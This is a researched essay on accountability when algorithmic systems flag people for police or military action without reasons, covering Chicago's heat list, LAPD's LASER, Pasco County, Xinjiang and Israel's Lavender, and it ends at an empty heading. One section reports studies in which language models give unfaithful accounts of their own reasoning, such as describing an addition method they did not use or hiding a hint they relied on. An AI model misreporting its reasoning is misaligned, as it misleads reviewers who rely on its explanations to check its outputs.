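# Human responsibility when AI supplies a target but not its reasons

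## What does it mean to flag a person without giving reasons?

Police forces, border agencies and armed forces use software that searches records about large numbers of people and singles some of them out as suspects, risks or, in war, targets. A flag is an output that singles out one person in this way. Usually, a human reviewer has to accept or reject the flag before anyone acts on it, for example by making an arrest or launching a strike.

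Some systems show the reviewer the facts about a person that led to the flag, in a form a human can check. They might show that he shared an address with a convicted smuggler, with the date and source of the entry. Such facts are the reasons for the flag. Other systems show only a name and a score. A flag without reasons, with or without a score, is a bare flag. The reviewer who receives one has formal authority over someone's liberty or life but very little to base a decision on.

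Police forces have directed their resources at high-risk people for centuries, according to the sociologist Sarah Brayne, who did fieldwork inside the Los Angeles Police Department. In the workshop session behind the National Academies' *Person-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), she said the new part is turning that judgement into a codified, numerical prediction. Speed is a further motive for armed forces. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) notes that the United States uses AI to get information to commanders faster and so speed up targeting, including in its war against Iran.

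### From data to action

Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme that has since ended, scored people using arithmetic simple enough to do by hand. The department gathered data from field interview cards, arrest reports and traffic citations. It gave people five points each for a violent crime on record, documented gang affiliation, an earlier arrest with a handgun, and being on parole or probation. The list was too long to use, so the department added one point for every contact with the police. It then ranked people by their totals, drew up bulletins on those at the top and told officers to find, stop and question them. Each stop counted as another contact, so, as Brayne noted, it raised the person's score and with it the chance of being stopped again.

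Other systems replace the formula with a machine-learning model. The advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch (2024) explains one such method, positive unlabeled learning, which an Israeli intelligence officer presented in 2023 as a way of finding new suspects. The developers begin with records of people whom the agency already suspects. An algorithm identifies the characteristics that mark those records, and the model then scores everybody else by how well they match. If the known suspects changed phones often, the model counts frequent phone changes against a person even though nobody wrote that rule. The score measures resemblance to people the agency already suspected, so a mistake or an overly broad definition in the starting records affects the scores of the whole population.

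The system flags everyone who scores above a threshold, which somebody has to choose. A lower threshold catches more of the people the agency wants to find, but it also produces more false positives (people flagged wrongly, such as civilians marked as combatants). Precision, the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the screened population who really are what the system looks for. When the base rate is very low, a model that seldom errs about any one person can still produce a list on which most names are wrong, because even a small error rate across so many other people can produce more false positives than correct flags.

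The reviewer then accepts or rejects the flag, and someone, not necessarily the reviewer, acts. For example, an officer makes a stop, a border guard turns a traveller back, or an aircrew releases a bomb. Even a correct flag does not settle what to do. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that a targeting system may correctly identify an enemy combatant and still miss whatever would make a human doubt that he should be attacked. The standard example in the ethics of war is the naked soldier, a lawful target caught bathing.

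### A record that shows only a score

Suppose a reviewer opens the following record. The example is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | 40-2291 |
| Score | 87 |
| Threshold | 80 |

She can see that 87 is more than 80. Here is what she cannot tell:

- **What the 87 measures.** It could be a probability, a position in a ranking, or a sum of points on a scale that somebody made up. Even if it is meant as a probability, it deserves that reading only if someone has compared past scores with what turned out to be true.
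- **Which facts produced it.** Under the Los Angeles formula, one man could reach ten points through a violent crime and a handgun arrest, and another through an alleged gang tie and five police stops. The total is the same.
- **Where those facts came from and how old they are.**
- **Whether the identifier belongs to the right human being.** If it stands for a phone, the phone may have changed hands. Human Rights Watch warns that people in conflict zones often switch numbers and devices in an emergency.
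- **What the system was built to find.** "Member", "associate" and "person at risk" are very different things to be.
- **Whether anything counts in the person's favour,** and whether the model had any way of taking it into account.
- **How often people with scores like this one turn out to be false positives.**
- **Why the threshold is 80,** who set it, and whether it stood at 90 last week.
- **Whether there is any corroboration,** meaning evidence for the flag that does not come from the system that produced it.
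- **What she ought to do about it.** John Hollywood of the research organisation RAND told the National Academies workshop that risk scores gave too little information to guide intervention in Chicago, where police had a list of people likely to shoot someone or be shot.

She could look for the answers, but then she would be running her own investigation, and the flag would have supplied only its starting point. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) argue that the safety of advisory systems has to depend on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a faulty output. The reviewer of record 40-2291 can disregard the output, but she can hardly challenge or correct it, because it contains no statement about the person that she could show to be false.

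### Four ways reasons go missing

The same bare record can come about in four quite different ways, and what would fix it depends on which one is at work.

A system may give no reasons because its model is too complex to explain. A machine-learning model may combine many variables through relationships that no person designed. *Data over dialogue* (2025) borrows the scholar Jenna Burrell's idea of a mismatch between such mathematics and human-scale reasoning, and distinguishes it from the more ordinary case of a user who lacks technical training. Training would not help with the mismatch. Even if an engineer printed out every number inside the model, the reviewer would still have no reasons.

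Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that complexity prevents explanation less often than people suppose. They point out that whoever builds the system chooses how opaque a model to use, and that the loss of performance from choosing a more explainable one varies and may often be small. They add that an agency can disclose useful things even about a model nobody can explain, such as its objectives and training data. This is true, but such disclosure helps an auditor or a court more than it helps the reviewer, because knowing what data went into a model helps her judge the system but doesn't tell her why this person scored 87.

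Reasons may also exist but be kept secret. Cofone and Strandburg examine the two usual justifications for secrecy, that people would game the system if they knew how it worked and that the method is a trade secret. They find that both apply in fewer cases than the people who invoke them claim. Disclosure makes gaming a serious threat only if the system relies on imperfect proxies for what it is meant to detect, the disclosure reveals something people can change, changing it is worth their while, and the change improves their score without making them any less what the system looks for. Telling people that the system counts frequent phone changes could therefore help them game it, but telling them that it counts arrests would help little, because nobody can undo an old arrest. The case for trade secrecy is weak when a government has paid a developer to build a custom system, because the contract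 already covers the cost of inventing it.

These arguments for secrecy concern the person flagged, who might game the system, and competing firms, which might copy it. The reviewer is neither, so an agency could show her what it hides from both. Intelligence services have a further motive that can apply to the reviewer too, which is to protect the informant or the intercepted call behind an entry.

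In other cases, the reviewer could in principle see and understand the reasons, but they don't appear on her screen. Anyone with the Los Angeles formula and a person's file could list which entries earned which points. An interface that displayed only the total would leave this out, although none of it is complex or confidential. The omission is a design choice, and it can be part of the product's appeal, since, as Blanchard and Bruun observe, these systems relieve users of the need to go through the intelligence material by hand. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026) describes an alternative to the bare flag, designed for the Brazilian armed forces, that would give the operator each threat estimate together with the chain of evidence behind it, traceable to the data sources. This is only a design on paper, and is no evidence of how well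 it would work in use.

The remaining and least obvious possibility is that the reviewer gets a fluent explanation that does not reflect how the flag arose. Language models can write such text about anything, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, report that vendors advertise them to militaries for drafting briefings and "narrative explanations". Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the causal factors that produced the output (*Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, 2026). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, collect evidence that the reasoning a model writes out is often unfaithful. In one case, researchers traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Part of the internal computation resembled looking up a rough answer in a table. When asked how it got the result, the model described the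 schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

In another experiment, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the question. Two models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint only about 25 and 39 per cent of the time, respectively. Barez and colleagues concede that such tests can overstate the problem, and they still think written reasoning is useful for communication and monitoring. The experiments also tested models answering questions, not systems that flag people. But a reviewer of flags could still be misled. Suppose the text beneath the score of 87 mentions a call to a known smuggler, while the score in fact came from three changes of address. She checks the call, finds that it took place, and accepts the flag. The call may be worth knowing about, but it was not a reason for the flag. She still doesn't know the actual reason, though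 she believes she has checked it.

### People, buildings and places

Many systems flag something other than a person. According to the National Academies, place-based predictive policing uses past crime data and features of the surrounding area to find "hot spots" and direct police resources there. A hot spot does not identify any individual, though everyone who lives in it may then encounter more police. Militaries also have both systems that flag people and systems that flag other things. Human Rights Watch distinguishes the Israeli system called the Gospel, which lists buildings and other structures for attack, from Lavender, which it says scores residents of Gaza for suspected membership of armed groups. The Israeli military disputes this account of Lavender. In a statement that appears in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it describes a database for cross-referencing intelligence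 sources and denies that this is a list of operatives eligible for attack.

Flagging a place can be hard to separate from flagging a person. According to media reports that Human Rights Watch relies on, the Gospel's categories include the family homes of suspected militants. A flag on such a home is only as reliable as the suspicion about the man. The organisation also describes an Israeli military map that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each by how much of its population had left. Such a map names no one, but if the phone data behind it are wrong, a commander may think a block is empty while families are still in it.

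### Systems that advise and weapons that select

The systems discussed so far are decision-support systems, which advise a human who formally makes the decision. Autonomous weapons are different. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of a United Nations expert group, provisionally characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. The group's chair told a United Nations meeting that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. An autonomous weapon need not involve AI, and some classifications include landmines.

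For Blanchard and Bruun, false positives show most clearly how autonomous weapons differ from decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a fighter attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a human believes the output and acts on it. The human reviewer is therefore a safeguard that the autonomous weapon lacks, at least in principle. Wood and colleagues worry that a system that recommends targets lets people offload onto it the weighty decision of who might live or die.

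Whether a system is an autonomous weapon can depend on how people use it, not just on its hardware. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. By the same logic, if a reviewer approved every flag from a decision-support system without looking, the system would differ from an autonomous weapon mostly in having a record of human approval.

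### Answerability and liability

When a flag turns out to be wrong, it is easy to confuse the answerability of the people involved with their liability. Answerability is the duty to explain and defend a decision to someone entitled to ask. Liability is the legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation for a wrong.

The philosopher Antony Duff separates them with a damaged car in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009). You come home to find your parked car smashed, and I tell you I drove into it. You should not blame me yet, but you may demand an explanation, and you may criticise me if I shrug and walk off. If I swerved to avoid a child and tell you so, I have answered for the damage and am not to blame for it. If I have no such explanation, or if I swerved to avoid a snail, you may blame me. Duff finds the same order in a criminal trial, where the prosecution must first prove that the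 defendant committed the offence, and the defendant can then still escape conviction with a defence such as duress. (Duff uses "liability" for moral blame as well as for conviction; the definition above covers only the legal sense.) *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) applies this order to the people who direct AI systems, who owe an answer first and face blame only if the answer fails.

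Answering also requires someone to answer to. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, describes a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose consequences. The forum might be a court, a superior officer or a parliamentary committee.

If such a forum asked the reviewer of record 40-2291 why she approved action against this person, she could reply that the score of 87 was above the threshold of 80, but if she were honest she would have nothing to add. Her answer would explain how the procedure works but leave out the person. *No One to Blame* (2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for arrangements in which someone is responsible on paper but lacks the actual authority to intervene. Her position is slightly different, because she had the authority to refuse but knew nothing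 about the person on which to base a decision. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI insists that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for decisions to use force. That rules out blaming the software, but it leaves open whether the human who must answer is the reviewer, the officer who set the threshold, or whoever decided that a score was enough to show her.

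## What happened when police were given lists of people?

From 2012 to 2019, the Chicago Police Department scored people on how likely they were to become a "party to violence", which meant shooting someone or getting shot. The department called this the Strategic Subject List, and officers called it the heat list. Its public record is unusually full, so it is the best case for studying what officers do when someone is flagged.

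### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The first version of the model used only two facts about a person: how many people arrested with him had later become homicide victims, and how many people arrested with any of his fellow arrestees had. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology added up these links over five years, gave recent ones more weight, and fitted a curve on which risk rose ever faster as links accumulated. For people with many links, it gave a risk thousands of times that of the general public. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in their RAND evaluation *Predictions put into practice*, suspect that such figures reflected the shape of the curve more than real danger. The institute capped the score at "500+".

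Police headquarters reviewed the scores, adjusted the selection using its own intelligence, and on 26 March 2013 put 426 people on the list. District commanders then had to decide, without specific instructions, what to do about the people in their area. The RAND team interviewed commanders or their deputies in all 22 districts and sat in on 48 of the presentations at which commanders accounted for their work. In more than two-thirds of these, no one mentioned the list. When senior officers did offer advice, one suggestion was to stop arresting listed people for minor offences and find ways to detain them for longer. Mostly, commanders told their officers to contact listed people, either by visiting their homes or by approaching them when they saw them in the street.

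The researchers needed a comparison group to find out whether being listed changed what happened to people, but the department would not assign people to the list at random. They could still build one because each district had a quota and headquarters used its discretion, which left many people with similar scores off the list. The team started from 17,754 people with an arrest record and at least one link to a homicide victim, and weighted them so that as a group they resembled the listed people in age, arrests and earlier contact with the police. Each unlisted person counts *p*/(1 − *p*) times, where *p* is the estimated chance that someone with their history would be listed, so a person with an 80 per cent chance counts as four people and a person with a 20 per cent chance counts as a quarter of one. The weighted group had an effective sample size of about 273. After weighting, listed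 people still had somewhat higher scores and more second-degree links, and the team corrected for these differences separately.

The researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the risk of being shot or killed over the next year. They also found no effect on the city as a whole. Monthly homicides fell by about 3.9 when the list was introduced, but they were already declining. When the researchers used the same method to test each of the six preceding months as if the list had started then, they found a larger fall every time.

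The one difference was that listed people were 2.88 times as likely as their matches to be arrested for a shooting. The estimate is based on only nine people on the list and five in the matched group, and it counts arrests, not convictions. Officers had been stopping and questioning listed people more often, but the extra contact did not account for the arrests. The department's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If that is right, people the model had picked out as possible homicide victims became the first suspects police considered when someone else was killed. Saunders and colleagues say this may have helped police catch people who really had fired a gun. They doubt that the list provoked any shootings, but they cannot rule it out, partly because the records gave no shooting date for four of the nine arrests.

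The model did not distinguish between someone likely to shoot and someone likely to be shot, although the two call for quite different visits from officers.

The Chicago Police Department replied within days of publication with *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). The department correctly pointed out that RAND had studied how officers used the predictions, not how accurate they were. It also objected that RAND had looked at the first few months of Version 1, whereas the police were now using Version 5, which it called more than three times as accurate. The newer model relied on a person's own recent history, such as how often he had been shot or arrested for violence. Visits now took place in every district, with social workers and community members present.

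So the RAND results don't show how well the later model worked, and that model never had a comparable test. According to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the department nor RAND evaluated Versions 2 to 5, yet the department stated that "repeated quantitative evaluations" had shown Version 5 to be very accurate. The modellers reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people on an improved version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is much higher than the rate for Version 1, on which three of the 426 people were killed in a year, but the first figure counts involvement in gun violence and the second counts only killings.

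The list had grown much larger by the time the Inspector General examined it, with scores for 399,412 people in July 2018. Anyone arrested for any offence in the four years before the calculation received a score, but someone who had been shot and not arrested did not. Every member of the department could see the scores on an internal dashboard, and from March 2015 officers were writing them into arrest reports, so outside agencies received them too. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The model also counted arrests that had ended in acquittal or without charges. Under the department's rules, a person who had received a warning visit could face harsher charges if arrested again.

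The Inspector General's interviews show that some officers made their own assumptions about what a score meant. One district commander estimated that 95 per cent of people with a score were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were gang members. In the department's own data, 16.3 per cent were confirmed gang members. An officer with that belief would treat having a score as evidence of gang membership, when it established only that the police had once arrested the person. The department shut the programme down on 1 November 2019.

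### Robert McDaniel

Robert McDaniel was 22 when the police came to his door in the summer of 2013. *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence*, Gorner's *Chicago Tribune* story from that year, describes a cordial visit from the district commander, who mentioned that she had a folder on him and warned him of the consequences if he committed more crimes. Knight Science Journalism adds that she knew his best friend had been killed and told him the same could happen to him. McDaniel had several arrests but only one minor conviction.

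The Verge's *Heat Listed* (2021) tells the story mostly from McDaniel's side. His visitors, who included a social worker, told him that an algorithm had rated him more likely to be involved in a shooting than 99.9 per cent of Chicagoans. They could not say whether he would be the shooter or the victim. Afterwards, he says, officers hung around the shop where he worked and questioned his managers, and neighbours who had seen the police leave without arresting him decided that he was an informer. When he explained that a computer had picked him, he sounded even more like one. Eventually someone fired at him from a car and hit him in the knee, and McDaniel believes that the list caused the shooting it had predicted.

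The Verge could not confirm the shooting from police records, and the department declined to comment on his case. His account is compatible with RAND's finding of no overall increase in shootings of listed people, since an average over 426 people could easily hide one man's experience. But that finding does mean his case cannot be treated as typical. It seems safest to take it as evidence of a danger the designers had not planned for, which is that neighbours will notice a police visit and look for a reason behind it.

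When The Verge asked about the programme in 2014, a police commander said, "If you end up on that list, there's a reason you're there."

### Bulletins in Los Angeles

In Los Angeles, the points system of Operation LASER fed into a Chronic Offender Bulletin, which gave officers much more than a score: it listed a person's photograph, address, arrest history, alleged gang affiliation, vehicles and latest encounters with the police. An officer can check these facts. The standard bulletin also carried a warning, approved by the City Attorney's Office, that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone could not justify detaining anyone.

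The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) found that practice was looser. Some stations put several people on a single sheet and left out the arrests that had put them there, so officers could see who had been flagged but little about why. One station's bulletins told officers to stop the person or, in later versions, to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". Of the eight stations that the auditors visited, two did not use the points, and five accepted informal referrals from colleagues. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had zero points. The programme was supposed to concentrate on violent repeat offenders, but 44 per cent of the people whose points were itemised had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

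Brayne described a feedback loop in which every stop raised a person's score. Department staff told the auditors that only encounters involving a gun were meant to add the extra point. That would have weakened the loop considerably, but the auditors found no document that defined the rule.

As far as anyone can tell, the bulletins led officers to do less than critics feared. When officers tried to find a listed person to check on him, they failed about 70 per cent of the time. The database contained many stops and arrests, but for about half of all its entries the auditors could not tell whether the programme had prompted them. The department's research partner had credited Operation LASER with a 56 per cent fall in homicides in its first district between 2011 and 2012, but the operation also sent patrols to hot spots, so the figure is weak evidence of the list's effect. Government Technology's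 *LAPD to Halt Some Data Programs After Critical Audit* reported that the police chief, Michel Moore, decided to end the person-based programme after the audit.

### The "prolific offenders" of Pasco County

The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, wanted officers to act on his list, and they did. *Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020), a *Tampa Bay Times* investigation, describes how the list was made. A computer gave people points for each arrest, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. It raised the score of anyone who appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Every three months, before deputies saw the list, analysts reviewed the highest scorers by hand and chose 100 people. But the office's manual did not say how analysts should choose the most closely watched targets, called the "Top 5".

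In five years the programme covered almost 1,000 people, at least a tenth of them under 18, and deputies made more than 12,500 checks. They visited Rio Wojtecki, who was 15, at least 21 times in about four months. More than once they acknowledged that he was staying out of trouble, but told him they had to keep coming because he was a target. If a family would not cooperate, deputies looked for long grass or missing house numbers and wrote a citation.

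In the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the office defends the scoring as based only on criminal history, and credits the programme with a 35.6 per cent fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019. The newspaper found similar falls in neighbouring jurisdictions. The office answered that its neighbours followed the same philosophy, but several of them told the paper they did not use algorithms to pick priority offenders. The office also dismissed as disgruntled the former deputies who had spoken of harassment, and some of them were indeed suing the sheriff.

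Later evidence weakened that last defence. Lawyers at the Institute for Justice, who represented four residents, obtained an email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". The institute's *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that the sheriff settled in December 2024, just before trial, paid a six-figure sum and promised never to revive the programme. He admitted that the checks had violated the residents' constitutional rights, including their right to due process. His office had already told the court in 2023 that it was phasing out the list, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024).

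### Detention on a flag in Xinjiang

In the Chinese region of Xinjiang, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform gathers data about residents, focusing mainly on Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, and flags those it treats as potentially threatening. Human Rights Watch reports that some of the people flagged were sent to political education camps. For its report *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), researchers obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use with the platform and examined its code to see which kinds of behaviour it singled out. If someone used an unusually large amount of electricity, for example, the app would send an official to ask about it. The official could thus receive a reason of sorts, and one he could check, but it was a very poor reason for suspecting anyone of terrorism.

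Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), an English translation of a leaked bulletin, states that between 19 and 25 June 2017 the platform notified local governments in four southern prefectures of 24,412 "suspicious persons". After "verification and handling work", officials criminally detained 706 of them and sent 15,683 to "education and training", so about two-thirds of the people flagged lost their liberty. The Irish Times' *China Cables*, citing the same document, adds that officials put a further 2,096 under preventative surveillance. In a response published by ICIJ, the journalists' consortium behind the papers' publication, the Chinese government called them "pure fabrication and fake news" and described the centres as vocational training to prevent terrorism.

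If the bulletin is genuine, officials reviewed the flags before acting, but the numbers cannot show how carefully. A high detention rate would be expected if the platform were accurate or if the reviewers had orders to fill the camps.

### When the flag is a face

With face recognition, the police already have a crime and a picture of somebody, and the software searches a collection of photographs for people who look similar. It returns a name, sometimes with a similarity score. The reason for the flag is the resemblance, which any reviewer can check by comparing the two pictures. But this check is nearly useless, because the software has searched perhaps millions of faces for the ones most like the suspect's, so an innocent person it returns will usually look like the suspect too.

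The same problem weakens a common form of corroboration, the photo line-up. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and daughters for stealing watches, after software matched a still from a shop's video to his old driving-licence photograph. Before the arrest, a detective had shown a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked out Williams. She had seen only the video, not the theft itself, so her choice added little more than a second opinion on the resemblance. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody, and Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024. In 2023 the city's police wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking, again after a face search and a photo line-up. This time the witness was the victim, but even a victim can easily mistake a face for the culprit's when software has chosen it for its likeness.

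The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that 23 American police departments it had found kept detailed records of their face searches. Fifteen of them had arrested people the software named, without independent evidence tying those people to the crime, often against the departments' own rules. The newspaper counted at least eight known wrongful arrests in the country. The true number of errors is certainly higher, because a mistake becomes known only when someone can prove it and says so publicly. The count also gives no error rate, since nobody knows how many searches led police to the right person.

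### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

The three American lists are no longer used, but agencies have not abandoned software that picks out individuals. The largest new effort is in immigration enforcement. In April 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave a contract worth about $30 million to Palantir, whose software Los Angeles had used to produce its bulletins. Palantir was to build ImmigrationOS, a platform intended partly to help select people for deportation.

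ICE officers have also been using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government records for a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status. By his account, an officer could disregard even a birth certificate showing that the person was American. If he reported them accurately, an officer may trust the match over evidence against it, which goes further than arresting someone without corroboration.

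The main tool for assessing individuals in England and Wales is older and is used in prisons and probation. Staff complete the Offender Assessment System (OASys) from interviews and records, and it produces scores for the risk of reoffending. Since staff enter the answers themselves, they can see much of what a score is based on. The Ministry of Justice has also studied whether government data could help predict who will commit murder. After the campaign group Statewatch revealed the project in April 2025, the ministry said it was for research only.

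### Who was told why, and who could object

By the spring of 2016, Chicago police had visited more than 1,300 people with high scores, according to a newspaper report quoted by the research group Upturn. Nearly everyone else with a score heard nothing. Police told the people they visited about their risk but not how it was calculated, and the department refused to publish all the variables, citing proprietary technology. By 2016, however, newer versions of the list showed officers specific risk factors beside the names, according to what the department and its modellers told Saunders and colleagues.

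Half of the stations visited by the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General sent letters telling people that the department had identified them as having repeated arrests. The department abandoned the programme while working on a revised version with disclosure and a right of appeal. In Pasco County, people knew they were targets because deputies kept telling them, but they did not necessarily know why. The sheriff's office said that Rio Wojtecki was in a gang, which he and his mother denied, and would not reveal its evidence because it was "active criminal intelligence". The residents who did get an answer had to sue in federal court for more than three years.

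Ordinary criminal procedure offers some protection after an arrest, because a judge will eventually look at the evidence. But most of the burden of these lists came from extra police attention, and Saunders and colleagues note that no court had reviewed the use of predictions to choose people for it. A prediction is also harder to contest than a mistaken identification. A man the police mistake for a thief can show that he was somewhere else, but nothing McDaniel did in 2013 could have shown that he would not be involved in a shooting in 2014. He could have disputed the facts behind his score, but only if he had known what they were.

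## What is known about military systems that name people to attack?

A person whom a military system flags as a target gets no visit and no chance to object before the strike. The public also knows far less about these systems than about the police lists, because armed forces rarely publish audits of how they choose targets. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous soldiers, official denials, and officials who have described parts of unpublished inquiries.

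### The first account of Lavender

On 3 April 2024, the magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published the first detailed description of Lavender, the Israeli system that rates residents of Gaza for suspected membership of armed groups. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked with AI-generated targets. The magazine also shared their accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's coverage is not independent confirmation.

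The officers said that in earlier wars, the only people the army attacked in their homes were senior commanders. Before such an attack, an officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, find his address and find out when he was there. Analysts could do this by hand for a list of a few dozen names. After 7 October the army decided that every member of the military wing was a target, whatever his rank, but it did not know who most of the junior members were.

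According to the officers, the army's Lavender system gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Four of them said that it had marked some 37,000 people at its peak, though the number changed with the rating threshold. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that when targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. At times the army defined a Hamas operative so broadly that the list filled up with police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that data on such workers was also used to train it. If so, the model learned to flag people with the communication habits of public employees as well as those of fighters.

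About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that it had been right about affiliation with Hamas in 90 per cent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt the lists without asking why the system had picked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. The sources said they were essentially asked to treat the system's decision to mark someone as an order.

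For suspected junior militants, the reviewer only had to check that the target was a man, since the armed wings have no women, and could do this by listening to a voice. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and had "zero added value as a human". The check could catch a wrongly identified target only if that person was a woman. B. said that a militant would often give his phone to a son, a brother or another man, who was then bombed at home with his family, and that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind.

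The 20-second figure often repeated in later commentary comes only from B., although other sources described the same check. Some of the officers also defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought verifying a junior militant in wartime was a waste of time, and accepted that some attacks would be mistakes. These officers do not seem to have come forward only to condemn the army, which makes their description of the procedure somewhat more believable.

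### "Where's Daddy?"

To bomb a person, an air force needs his location as well as his rating. The officers said that several other programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?", tracked thousands of marked people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them entered his family home. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One source said that he had added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

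By this account, the army usually struck at night, when families were at home. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilians to be killed for each junior operative marked by Lavender. B. said that the limit later fell to five and then rose again. Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on these men, to save the expensive ones. On several occasions the army struck a house when the man was not there, because nobody had verified his location in real time. A family could therefore be killed even when Lavender had identified the man correctly.

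Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" is said to do, but could not confirm other technical details. Abraham also cites United Nations figures showing that 6,120 people, more than half of those killed in the first month of the war, belonged to 1,340 families. These figures are consistent with a policy of bombing homes, but they don't show how many of those strikes began with a Lavender rating, because the army also chose houses in other ways.

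### The Israeli military's reply

In its published reply to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) says that Lavender is a database, not a list of people cleared for attack, and denies using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. Commanders must weigh the military advantage of each strike against the expected harm to civilians, case by case rather than by category. The IDF also says that the clear majority of munitions were precision-guided, and it rejects outright any claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

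The denial that any system makes such predictions is hard to believe, because an IDF officer described one in public. In a 2023 lecture on finding new suspects, the head of data science at Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold". The IDF was also milder in its statement to +972, where it described the software as "auxiliary tools" that help officers decide whether someone is a militant. That description is compatible with a system that scores people.

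The reply is harder to dismiss on the reviewer's role. The same lecturer said that people make the final decisions, and the army's written rules may well have required independent verification throughout. But Abraham's sources say that the army waived this verification for junior targets in the first months, and a description of the directives does not answer that allegation. Those sources are six anonymous officers, who cannot establish what happened in every unit. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence institute, concludes that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

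### The Washington Post's account

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a separate Washington Post investigation into the same question, drew on documents the newspaper obtained and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems. Many of them were anonymous too, including a soldier who would not be named because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without permission.

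Three people told the Washington Post that Lavender, developed in 2020, scores people on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Before the war, an analyst needed two pieces of intelligence from human sources to validate one of its predictions. Two people said the army cut the requirement to one when the war began. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel, the system that lists buildings, could take from three minutes to five hours.

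But the Post's sources also described much weaker checks. The soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male. This person thought halving the intelligence work was acceptable in wartime, but objected that "then they sometimes cut all the work".

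To find the people Lavender had flagged, soldiers obtained live photographs of people inside their homes and matched the faces against pictures of Hamas members. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody had established whether the men were still active. A match can show that the man in the house is the man in the database, but it adds no evidence that he is a militant.

The IDF told the newspaper that the tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". An intelligence official said an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

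*What is Human in Judgment?* cites this investigation when it calls the first reports of seconds-long decisions "likely incorrect". It suggests that the use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence that human commanders had accepted. The investigation only partly supports this. Three minutes is longer than 20 seconds, but the range covers buildings as well as people, and the Post's sources repeat the most damaging part of the earlier story, the check that the target was male. The point about confidence levels is also consistent with Abraham's reporting, since his sources described commanders who knew the error rate and accepted it. It seems likely that some units reviewed targets in seconds at some times, but this was probably not the rule for every target throughout the war.

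### What the reviewer could have known

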